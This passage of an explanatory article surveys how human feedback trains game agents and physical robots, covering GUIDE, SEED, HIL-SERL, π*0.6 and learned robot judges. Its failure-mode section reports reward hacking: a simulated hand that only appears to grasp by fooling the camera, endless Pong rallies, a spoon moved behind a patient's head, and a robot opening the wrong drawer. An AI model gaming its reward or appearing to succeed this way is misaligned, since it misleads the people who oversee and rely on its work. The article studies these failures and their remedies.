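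With all ten, the agent averaged 187 in Bowling, 21 per cent above the expert, while Double DQN, trained on the game's score alone, reached 70.5. But Xiao and colleagues put Deep TAMER, which ignores the game's score, at around 180, so combining the two signals added little in Bowling. The case for combining them is stronger in Skiing, where the player learns only at the end how many gates they missed. There, the agent matched a human expert and beat a version that took the action the feedback network predicted to be best. In Bowling, marks on actions alone were nearly as good as marks on both states and actions, but marks on states alone were not enough to reach a high score. This agrees with Knox and Stone's view that feedback is mostly about actions.

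The bonus never fades and isn't potential-based, so the agent could get stuck collecting it in one place early in training, when the network had seen few marks. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty whenever the screen barely changed. They suggested turning the bonus into a potential as future work.

### GUIDE

*GUIDE* adds the trainer's live mouse ratings to the programmed reward at every step:

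total reward = rating + programmed reward

The system allows a fixed delay for the trainer's reactions, set at 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the two maze games. The researchers chose these delays by trying the system themselves, and the same delay may not suit every trainer. In the hide-and-seek game, agents' scores were related to their trainers' reaction times, and the researchers think the system matched quicker trainers' ratings to the right actions more often.

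The trainer rates the agent for ten minutes, then a model takes over and supplies the ratings for another ten. The model learns from four fifths of the attempts and is tested on the rest to avoid overfitting. The agent learns from images using DDPG.

The 50 trainers were told only to assess how the agent was doing. Most earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often the designers themselves. The 30-point gain in the maze games came from the 15 trainers with the best test scores, but the average across all 50 also beat training on the reward alone by a wide margin. That average was up to 40 points above a continuous version of Deep TAMER, and more trainers reached any given level of success with *GUIDE*.

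The maze games happen to protect *GUIDE* from positive reward cycles. Ratings range from −1 to +1 and the programmed reward subtracts 1 per step, so an agent can't gain net reward by wandering, even if the trainer always gives the top rating. However, a constant rating of +1 cancels the time penalty, leaving only the discount factor and the 15-second limit as incentives to finish quickly. A task without a step penalty would lack this protection, and the bonus from ratings wouldn't fade, because the model that stands in for the trainer keeps rating after the person leaves.

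*GUIDE* doesn't show how much the stand-in contributes. Its predictions on new attempts looked sensible, but the researchers did not train agents without it for the second ten minutes, so some of the later improvement may have come from the programmed reward. The stand-in is also built on the assumption that a person always gives the same rating to the same action in the same state, which conflicts with most of the evidence on how people rate.

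In 2025, Ji and Chen addressed that last weakness by keeping *GUIDE*'s first stage and replacing the stand-in with their reward model fitted to comparisons. Both methods include the feedback in the reward. Neither study tested the alternative that worked best for Knox and Stone, in which feedback guides the agent's actions and the reward alone determines what it learns to value.

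## How is human judgement used to train physical robots now?

Most of the agents that combined feedback with a reward were trained in games or simulators, where they could practise quickly and safely. A physical robot can't practise faster than real time. At 20 decisions a second, the 50 million steps that each Atari agent took in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues would take 29 days without a break, and the robot's joints and grippers would wear throughout. Chisari and colleagues add that an untrained robot is likely to do something dangerous, and that someone usually has to equip the workspace to measure the reward and reset the objects after each attempt. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a line of code can check whether a cup is on its saucer. In a real kitchen, a person or a camera with a trained model has to check.

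Recent systems deal with this by starting with a robot that already has some ability and asking people for fewer judgements, each covering more behaviour.

### Rating skills instead of motor commands

In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback*, Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues (2023) gave a robot arm a small library of ready-made skills for reaching, picking up, placing, pushing and opening the gripper. The policy chooses only a skill and its settings, such as where to grasp. An ordinary controller carries out the movement, which typically takes about 100 motor commands. A person can therefore give one rating for the whole skill instead of rating about 100 commands separately.

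The method, SEED (skill-based evaluative feedback), also lets the trainer rate a skill before the robot moves, and the robot carries out only the skills rated "good". A screen shows a camera image of the workspace, with a red dot at the location the robot has chosen and a green bar for the angle of its gripper. If the dot is too far from the handle of the broom the robot should pick up, the trainer presses "bad".

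SEED learns from ratings of −1, 0 or +1 for each skill and its settings, much like the version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions. Since nearly all the early choices are bad, SEED trains on equal numbers of good and bad examples once it has some of each. It also subtracts 0.1 when the chosen location isn't near any relevant object, so a small part of the learning signal comes from a programmed rule.

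SEED taught a Franka arm to sweep a toy into a dustpan with a broom, to put a toy in a drawer and close it, and to make a hot dog, which meant putting a skillet on a stove, a sausage in the skillet and then the sausage in a bun. TAMER, which received the same number of ratings but on single motor commands, never completed any of the three tasks, even though its training also included a reward for finishing.

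The main reward-trained baseline, MAPLE-aff, used the same kinds of skills as SEED. It learned from a reward for finishing the task and a programmed bonus for using skills in sensible places. Hiranaka and colleagues compared it with SEED on the first step of the hot-dog task, picking up the skillet. Within 250 decisions, SEED succeeded nine times on average and MAPLE-aff once. The researchers did not run MAPLE-aff on the whole task because it succeeded so rarely and might have caused damage.

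SEED also learned a simulated block-stacking task faster, in 800,000 motor commands, compared with the about four million that earlier work had reported for MAPLE-aff. This result is weaker evidence for human feedback, because SEED's ratings in simulation came from a program that used the same kind of hand-written rules as MAPLE-aff's bonus.

To measure safety, the researchers counted how often they had to press the emergency stop or reset the task by hand:

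| Task | MAPLE-aff, violations per 100 decisions | SEED, violations per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 8.50 | 1.11 |
| Putting the toy away | 1.19 | 0.40 |
| Making a hot dog | 3.54 | 0.51 |

SEED's decisions include those the trainer rejected, when the arm did not move, so part of its advantage comes from moving less. TAMER had 0.25 violations per 100 decisions in the sweeping task, but each decision was a single motor command. At that rate, there would be about 25 violations over the length of 100 skills.

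Only one person trained the robot on each physical task. Each trained it twice, and the second attempt went much better than the first, which suggests that the trainers were learning too. The method also requires someone to program suitable skills in advance, and the robot received object positions instead of having to interpret images.

### Taking over when the robot errs

Some tasks, such as pressing a memory card into a narrow slot, are hard to divide into ready-made skills. A rating is also of limited use when the card is tilting, because it doesn't show the robot how to straighten it. A person can take control at that moment and hand it back once the problem is solved. The person supplies the whole movement, whereas Corrective COACH requires only a direction of change.

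In HG-DAgger (the first letters stand for "human-gated"), the policy learns to copy what the person did while in control. It therefore also copies the person's hesitations and has no means of becoming faster than its teacher. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, collected the same kind of takeovers but used them for reinforcement learning. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

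1. An operator steers the robot by remote control to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, and the classifier gives it a reward of 1 when the task looks finished and 0 otherwise. The operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from.
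4. The system keeps two memories. Demonstrations go into one, the robot's own actions go into the other, and takeovers go into both.
5. A separate process trains the policy on batches drawn equally from the two memories, and regularly sends the latest version to the robot.

The classifier is usually more than 95 per cent accurate on test examples, and the researchers collect more examples if it makes too many mistakes. In grasping tasks, the robot also loses a little reward each time it operates its gripper, to discourage needless opening and closing.

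Storing takeovers in both memories gives them extra influence. If the memory with the demonstrations holds 5,000 steps and the other holds 50,000, a step from a takeover comes up 11 times as often in training as one of the robot's own.

The policy doesn't have to copy these steps, however. The algorithm, RLPD, is off-policy, which means that it can learn from actions that the current policy would not have taken. For each stored step, it moves the estimated action value towards

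r + γQ(s′, a′)

where *a′* is the action the current policy would take next. A takeover shows the robot what happens after the person's action, and the classifier's reward determines how valuable that action was. With a discount factor of 0.99, succeeding in 50 steps is worth 0.61 and succeeding in 100 steps only 0.37. If the robot finds a quicker way than the operator's, the quicker way will have the higher value.

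The operator can also help too much. Luo and colleagues warn against long takeovers that repeatedly finish the task for the robot, because these lead to overestimated values, especially early in training. They found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

They trained a separate policy for each task and compared it with imitation:

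| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a USB cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
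| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Across all 12 single tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial, while imitation succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average. For most tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, with the same number of attempts and about as many takeovers. For flipping, where taking over is impractical, the imitation method was a policy trained to copy 200 demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 100 trials, so a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

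In further tests on three tasks, the robot never succeeded when it had neither human demonstrations nor takeovers. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it succeeded 48 per cent of the time with the memory card, never with the dashboard and always at flipping. Takeovers therefore seem to matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting its movement to what it sees. As HIL-SERL's policies improved, takeovers became rarer and shorter and eventually stopped, whereas with HG-DAgger they did not reliably decline.

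These results are strong evidence that learning from human takeovers by trial and error works better than copying them. They don't show whether the learned classifier is as good as a programmed reward, because the experiments didn't compare the two with the same human help.

Later systems try to get more from each takeover. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the critic around what the person did, learning the values of actions close to the person's. Its tests covered five physical tasks, including precise assembly and handling deformable objects, each starting from 20 demonstrations. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises earlier methods of this kind for using reinforcement learning for the entire task without separating its stages.

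### How π\*0.6 estimates the advantage

HIL-SERL trains each policy for a single task. A vision-language-action model is a much larger policy that takes camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" and outputs the robot's movements. It first learns from demonstrations of many tasks on many robots. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds such models, says demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

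Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how the company improves these models with practice and human judgement. The method, Recap, starts from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then repeats four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to fix a mistake.
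2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts so far to predict how long the robot still needs to succeed.
3. The algorithm uses these predictions to label each recorded action as having a positive or a negative advantage.
4. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot then does the task, the input is always "Advantage: positive".

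Each step before the last earns a reward of −1. The success label determines the reward for the last step, which is 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. The value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps the robot is expected to need, or much lower if the robot is likely to fail.

To find the advantage of an action, the algorithm looks *N* steps ahead:

A = (sum of the next N rewards) + V(state after N steps) − V(state now)

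Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs another 300 steps to make an espresso. Fifty steps later, it predicts 230 more. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops a cup during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 400, the advantage is −50 − 400 + 300 = −150. Each task has a threshold, and actions with an advantage above it count as positive.

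The label changes the policy through Bayes' rule:

π(a | s, positive) = π(a | s) × P(positive | s, a) / P(positive | s)

Here π(a | s) describes the recorded behaviour, a mixture of demonstrations, takeovers and earlier versions of the policy. Suppose that the robot picks up a shirt by the collar in 20 per cent of the recordings and by the hem in the other 80 per cent. Using the collar has a positive advantage 90 per cent of the time, and using the hem has one 30 per cent of the time. Overall, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of the actions have a positive advantage, and 0.18 / 0.42 = 43 per cent of those use the collar. Conditioning the policy on a positive advantage therefore raises its probability of choosing the collar from 20 to 43 per cent.

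The expert's actions during a takeover always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always give good corrections. But they say that taking over disrupts the task and that experts are inconsistent, so they rely on takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and on the robot's practice to improve details such as speed.

### Who supplies the advantage?

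In COACH, the person supplies the advantage by judging actions as they happen, while in Recap the person only has to judge how the attempt ended. If a robot sends 50 commands a second and takes 200 seconds to fold a shirt, one label covers 10,000 commands, and Recap uses the value function to estimate which of them helped. Credit assignment then depends on the accuracy of the value function instead of the person's reaction time.

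COACH also relies on the trainer to raise their standards as the robot improves. Recap raises the standard by retraining the value function after each round. If the robot gets faster, the value function predicts fewer remaining steps, and a movement that used to be better than expected may no longer be. The change is gradual because the older attempts stay in the data. Takeovers are an exception because they always count as positive, which makes them closer to "right" labels than to advantages.

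The two methods also use the advantage differently. COACH makes an action less likely after negative feedback, by an amount that depends on the size of the feedback. Recap reduces the advantage to a positive or negative label, and learns from bad actions by copying them under the "negative" label. This suits large robot policies, many of which produce movements by gradually refining random noise. COACH's update requires the probability that the policy would choose a particular movement, which is hard to calculate for policies of this kind.

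Recap needs far more data than COACH did on the TurtleBot, but its tasks are also far more complex.

### What π\*0.6 achieved

Amin and colleagues tested Recap on a robot with two arms and three cameras, which folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso with a professional machine. They compared the final policy with the one they had before practice, which had learned the same tasks from demonstrations. Raters judged several aspects of each attempt, and the researchers combined these judgements to label the attempt a success or a failure.

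Practice more than doubled the robot's successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures. The final success rates were about 90 per cent or higher on every task except folding varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

Two experiments show that a robot can improve from success labels without takeovers. In one, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, it completed 50 per cent more items per hour. In the other, it had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

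Box assembly used both kinds of human help. Each round had 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original rate after the second. Box assembly and laundry are such different tasks that comparing their results doesn't show how much the takeovers contributed.

For the T-shirts and shorts, the researchers also tried two other ways of using the same data. One was a version of PPO, a policy-gradient method. The other, advantage-weighted regression, copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. Both completed far fewer items per hour than Recap, and the researchers had trouble using either to improve on the policy trained from demonstrations. All three methods used the same advantages, so how the policy uses them matters a good deal.

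A person still had to label the attempts, take over from the robot and reset the task. Physical Intelligence's next method, described in *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), concentrates on the most precise parts of a task, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw. The company says the method can speed up such tasks with a few hours of data, using a compact signal taken from the large model.

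Large policies can also learn from preferences. Liang and colleagues describe GRAPE, which ranks a policy's attempts by their success, likelihood under the policy and a cost that a pretrained model helps to define, then trains the policy on that ranking. PreferenceFlow gets preferences from human takeovers and uses them to guide a policy without changing its parameters. HAPO also learns from takeovers and, according to *Semantics-to-Contact*, helps large policies avoid unsatisfactory movements.

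### Training a model to judge robots

Researchers can use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, instead of a person to judge whether each attempt succeeded. To train a model to do this, they need recordings of failures as well as successes, but most large collections of robot recordings consist of successful demonstrations.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models on 45,000 recordings to score a robot's attempt at a task from 1 to 5. They turned videos of successful attempts into examples of failure by changing the instruction, so that a robot picking up a cup became a robot failing to pick up a spoon. They also cut videos short so that the task looked only partly done.

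They chose the five-point scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Robots learned more slowly when the judge predicted only success or failure than when it predicted progress, and five points worked about as well as a continuous scale. Robots trained with more accurate judges also performed better, with a correlation of 0.83.

*Robometer*, which combines progress labels with comparisons, learned from over a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot. It also learned to predict zero progress when a video showed a different task from the one instructed.

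The comparisons made a large difference. The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how well the model's final scores put failed, partly successful and successful attempts in order. A perfect ranking gives a τ of 1, and a random one gives about 0. A model trained only on progress reached 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding recordings of real failures raised it to 0.64. The four-billion-parameter RoboReward model reached 0.50 on the same test.

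### How well the judges agree with people

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of physical robots doing 52 tasks. Annotators had marked, frame by frame, when the robot completed part of a task and when it undid that part. The judges included general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which received only a fixed prompt, and models trained specifically to judge robots.

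The table shows how well some of them ranked finished attempts, and how well they detected a loss of progress from one second to the next. The general models saw frames from the whole video in order:

| Judge | Ranking of attempts (Kendall's τ) | Share of losses detected | Share of reported losses that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
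| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.60 | 20% | 69% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward (4 billion parameters) | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |

The best judges were good at telling which attempts went well. When attempts at a task differed in how much the robot completed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would have been right less than half the time. General models have improved quickly at this. In January 2026, the two RoboReward models ranked first and fourth among 22 models on their own benchmark, ahead of much larger general models, though that benchmark used different videos and a scale from 1 to 5.

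Following an attempt as it happened was much harder. Even GPT-6.1 Sol missed about three quarters of the losses. When it compared two images at a time, it detected 36 per cent of the losses, but only a third of those it reported were real. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf. Five of nine judges lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended with higher scores than before.

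General models detected dropped objects much more reliably than objects placed in the wrong spot. A drop looks like a setback in any task, but the judge has to check a placement against the instruction to tell a mistake from progress.

None of the judges could report that its view was inadequate, whereas the people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues could answer "can't tell". When the camera showed nothing of the task, most of the judges that compared pairs of images still reported progress. Additional cameras helped judges that had a separate input for each view.

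A common test of judges misses some of these weaknesses. It checks whether the score rises steadily over a successful video, so a score that simply increased with time, whatever the video showed, would get a perfect result. RoboReward did well on this test, with a correlation of 0.81, but detected almost none of the losses.

### What robots learn from these judges

An imperfect reward model can still help train a robot. *Robometer* started with π₀, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, which succeeded at a task 20 per cent of the time. A reinforcement learning method left π₀ unchanged and learned which random noise to give it as a starting point for its movements. The Robometer model supplied the reward and detected when the task was finished, so people only had to put the objects back.

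With *Robometer* as the judge, the robot's success rate rose to 85 per cent within 45 minutes. With RoboReward, it reached 55 per cent. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent with *Robometer* and stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the gap between 85 and 55 per cent amounts to six successes.

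Human judgement still seems to be better than a model's where researchers have compared the two. In a test on a physical robot by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, rewards from their eight-billion-parameter model trained a better policy than rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The policy came much closer than Gemini's to one trained with rewards from a person, but did not perform as well.

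These robots learned even though the judges often fail to notice when a robot loses progress. One likely reason is that the robots started from policies that could already do the task some of the time, so the judge mainly had to recognise the better attempts. Liang and colleagues conclude that today's best judges are reliable enough to choose between finished attempts or to filter training data, but they do not think any judge they tested is ready to guide a robot moment by moment.

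Liang and colleagues also describe Reward-DAgger, a method that uses *Robometer* as a judge to decide when to ask a person to take over from the robot.

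## How does training on human judgement go wrong?

Training failed for the virtual dogs that stayed outside to collect praise, and for the TurtleBot that drove off after its trainer praised it for staying still, because the algorithm misinterpreted the feedback. Training can also fail when the algorithm interprets the feedback as the trainer intended. In the simplest case, the trainer misjudged what happened.

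### A grasp that only looked like one

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp an object. People compared clips of its attempts, all from the same camera angle. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be holding the object.

On a flat screen, a robot hand in front of an object can look as if it is grasping the object. If people prefer both positions to a hand that is nowhere near the object, the reward model learns to give both a high reward, and hovering in front of the object is much easier to learn than grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. More comparisons would not have helped, because people would have kept making the same mistake. The evidence is a short animation, with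 no figures on how well the hand grasped afterwards.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, retell this story among 26 accounts of AI systems behaving unexpectedly. They use it to show that an agent can exploit a reward even when a person controls it. When the reward depends on what a person sees, training can change what the person sees without improving what the robot does. The white lines worked only because someone had noticed the illusion. A trainer in the same room as a robot can check for such illusions by walking round it.

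Models that judge robots make similar mistakes. In *RoboReward*, Lee and colleagues describe a robot that ended its attempt still holding a toy monkey above a towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave it five out of five for placing the toy. The same model gave only two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

### Endless rallies in Pong

Some of the Pong agents trained by Christiano and colleagues kept up very long rallies because their reward models had learned only from comparisons between clips from early in training. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that were not in those clips, where the model's predictions are little more than guesses. Human error can't explain the result, because a program made every comparison using the game's true reward.

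An untrained Pong player misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 early clips show the agent losing a point and only three show it winning one. Comparisons of these clips contain plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad, but almost none that getting it past the opponent is good. The reward model might learn to give −1 for a miss and about 0 for everything else. An agent can maximize this reward by returning every ball, so it has no reason to risk a winning shot.

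Fresh comparisons fix this because they come from the agent's current behaviour. Eventually, a person compares a clip in which the agent happens to win a point with one in which the rally continues. The person chooses the win, and the model learns that winning points also earns reward.

As long as the questions continue, their exact timing seems to matter less. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested this in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons. They gave PEBBLE the same number of answers on three schedules: a steady rate, more questions early, or more questions late. The schedule made no big difference in most tasks.

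With live critique, as in COACH, the trainer always judges the agent's current behaviour. The problem of outdated feedback returns if a model takes over when the trainer leaves, as in *GUIDE*.

### Learning the wrong cause

The early Pong clips lacked information the reward model needed. A reward model can also go wrong when the clips contain the right information, if an irrelevant feature happens to correlate with it.

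Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated tasks. A two-jointed arm had to reach a target, and an assistive robot had to feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch on the patient's arm. The researchers trained an expert policy on each task's known reward, then mixed in different amounts of random action to get attempts of varying quality. A program compared the attempts by their true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons per task. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained a new agent on the learned reward for a million steps.

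They tested each reward model on 1,770 comparisons between new attempts, and each agent on the real task. The agent trained on the true reward provides the standard:

| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success, agent trained on true reward | Success, agent trained on learned reward | Learned reward earned by the first agent | Learned reward earned by the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
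| Reaching | 96.6% | 83% | 10% | 3.4 | 45.0 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99% | 60% | 124.0 | 277.2 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 97% | 1% | 10.3 | 16.6 |

The last two columns show that the agents trained on the learned reward collected more of it than the successful agents did. Reinforcement learning therefore worked, and the fault was in the learned reward.

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded attempt brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward should rise as the spoon gets closer to the mouth from either side. But while the spoon is in front of the mouth, a reward that keeps rising as the spoon moves from front to back, even past the mouth, ranks positions the same way. The reward model learned something close to this second rule, which ranks a spoon 20 centimetres behind the head above one at the mouth. So the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

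The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the recorded attempts, fast movement was associated with slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This error hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the agent earned a large reward by spinning far faster than the arm had moved in any recorded attempt.

Test accuracy did not reveal these faults because the test attempts came from the same mixture as the training attempts. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse agents than models with 98.5 per cent.

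They tried several remedies:

- Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon, which the model needs.
- Letting the model see everything the preferences depend on mattered a great deal. In one set of feeding runs, agents succeeded 97 per cent of the time if the reward model received information about the food, and 4 per cent if it didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without it.
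- For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers gave the model a ready-made signal for whether the robot had scratched the itch.
- Penalising the agent for straying from the recorded behaviour made things worse. Another learned network supplied the penalty, and the agent exploited that too.

All the comparisons came from recordings made in advance. Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting more comparisons during training as a remedy, but the researchers ran only a preliminary test of this.

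### The wrong drawer

Learned rewards for physical robots have the same weakness, and it can stay hidden while the robot seems to be improving. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the HIL-SERL team) point out that researchers usually trust a reward model if it can tell successes from failures and the robot's success rate rises during training. They found that both can be true while the robot learns to act on the wrong object.

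The task was to open the middle one of several drawers. The researchers trained policies in simulation on four different rewards, then tested most of them on a Franka arm without further training. An attempt counts as "wrong drawer" if the robot opened the upper drawer further and failed to open the middle one:

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical robot | Wrong drawer, physical robot |
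|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| RoboReward | 23% | 26% | Not tested | Not tested |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Robometer, after putting other objects back | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

With Robometer as the reward, the robot succeeded more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often. These failures nearly tripled on the physical robot. Over eight training runs with each reward, the failure rate of this kind was 8.3 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's measure (p = 0.0002).

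Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. A randomly chosen success by the starting policy had an 85 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure. But the chance was only 54 per cent against a failure involving the wrong drawer. Most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise, so they raised the overall figure and hid the problem.

The average scores explain why training made it worse. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. If training maximises the score but also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, then in theory

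new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. As a rough illustration, give every attempt the average score for its kind, which is about 0.18 for the remaining failures, and set β to 0.5. Successes then rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, while the remaining failures fall from 69 to 47 per cent. Under a strong penalty, any outcome that scores above the average becomes more common. The reward model doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one.

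Researchers can use this to run a check before training. They let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, have a person or the simulator mark the wrong-object failures, and see whether these score higher than the attempts they could replace. Labelling 120 to 512 attempts by hand is feasible, whereas a single training run contains 5,040. The check was right in all nine of the studies by Luo and colleagues, who made the prediction before training in seven of them. On a task of stacking a red cube on a block, it identified the one arrangement of three in which training would make the policy stack the wrong cube more often. The share of attempts with this error rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

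The remedy in the table's last row removes the reward for moving the wrong thing. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started and redraws the images for Robometer to score, so opening the wrong drawer earns little. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, this eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent. The method requires a simulator but no human labels.

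Simpler remedies failed. Training more gently only slowed the problem. Withholding the reward from any attempt that moved another object also penalised successful attempts, because the robot often nudged the other drawers while opening the right one.

An agent can exploit a reward without achieving even partial success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent to assemble a nut, using a vision-language model to check whether it had finished. The model often marked the task as finished too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The proposed remedy uses demonstrations to improve the model's prompt.

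Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, train a model on successful demonstrations to predict how the scene should change next. They reward the robot for how closely the actual change matches the prediction in direction and size. A wrong movement therefore lowers the reward immediately, even late in an otherwise good attempt. They report that policies exploited this reward less and performed better, including on a physical robot.

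### When the trainer makes mistakes

In most of these cases, the answers were correct and the reward model still failed. Real trainers also press the wrong button, lose interest or can't decide. *B-Pref* tests how much this matters by giving a simulated trainer one fault at a time. Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and a version of the method of Christiano and colleagues on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each:

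| Simulated trainer | How it answers | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward | Fairly efficient |
| Noisy | Picks by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs most when clips are close | Often poor |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time | Often poor |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if both clips earn too little | Better than perfect answers on hard tasks such as four-legged walking |
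| Undecided | Calls a tie if the totals are close | Better than perfect answers on the same kind of task |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | No general conclusion |

The short-sighted trainer multiplies a step's reward by 0.9 for each step that follows it, so the first step in a 50-step clip gets less than 1 per cent of the last step's weight.

A perfect trainer always names a winner, even when one clip is only slightly better. The reward model then learns to separate two clips that are practically the same, so giving people a "tie" button may help.

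The evidence on skipping is less consistent. Tien and colleagues also simulated a trainer who skips pairs of bad clips, and their agents did far worse than agents trained on perfect answers, possibly because all the comparisons came from fixed recordings, so skipping left the reward model with little evidence about bad behaviour. In *B-Pref*, the trainer kept answering questions while the agent learned, and the threshold for skipping rose as the agent improved.

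Wrong answers are harder to deal with. Lee and colleagues tried to allow for errors much as Christiano and colleagues had, by training the reward model towards a probability of 0.95 for the chosen clip instead of 1. This helped only marginally with the mistaken trainer.

Starting from a rough reward, as in *Residual Reward Models*, works better. The researchers tested this on a simulated arm that presses a button:

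| Method | Success with 10% wrong answers | Success with 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 16% | 2% |
| Comparisons and a hand-written reward | 99% | 46% |
| Comparisons and a reward written by GPT-5 | 91% | 49% |
| Comparisons and a reward learned from demonstrations | 47% | 29% |

Much of this result depends on the rough hand-written reward, which already measures the distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal. Those distances are a large part of the information the robot needs. The remedy helps less with tasks that nobody can describe by formula, and the sharp drop between 10 and 15 per cent shows that it has limits.

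The simulated trainers in *B-Pref* never tire, and each shows the same fault at the same rate from the first question to the last. No two trainers ever disagree about the same agent. Metz and colleagues reviewed 141 papers on human feedback and concluded that applications often disregard human factors such as fatigue and disagreement.

People differ in how they use rating scales. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people rated recorded clips of simulated robots, and some put only one clip in certain rating categories. The method still worked well, with only a small performance gap between agents trained on human ratings and those trained on simulated ratings.

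### Who the trainers were

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from people who already knew how the algorithm worked. Paper authors trained the TurtleBot, Nexi, the Minecraft agents and the backflipping robots. They knew what kind of feedback the algorithms needed and wanted them to succeed.

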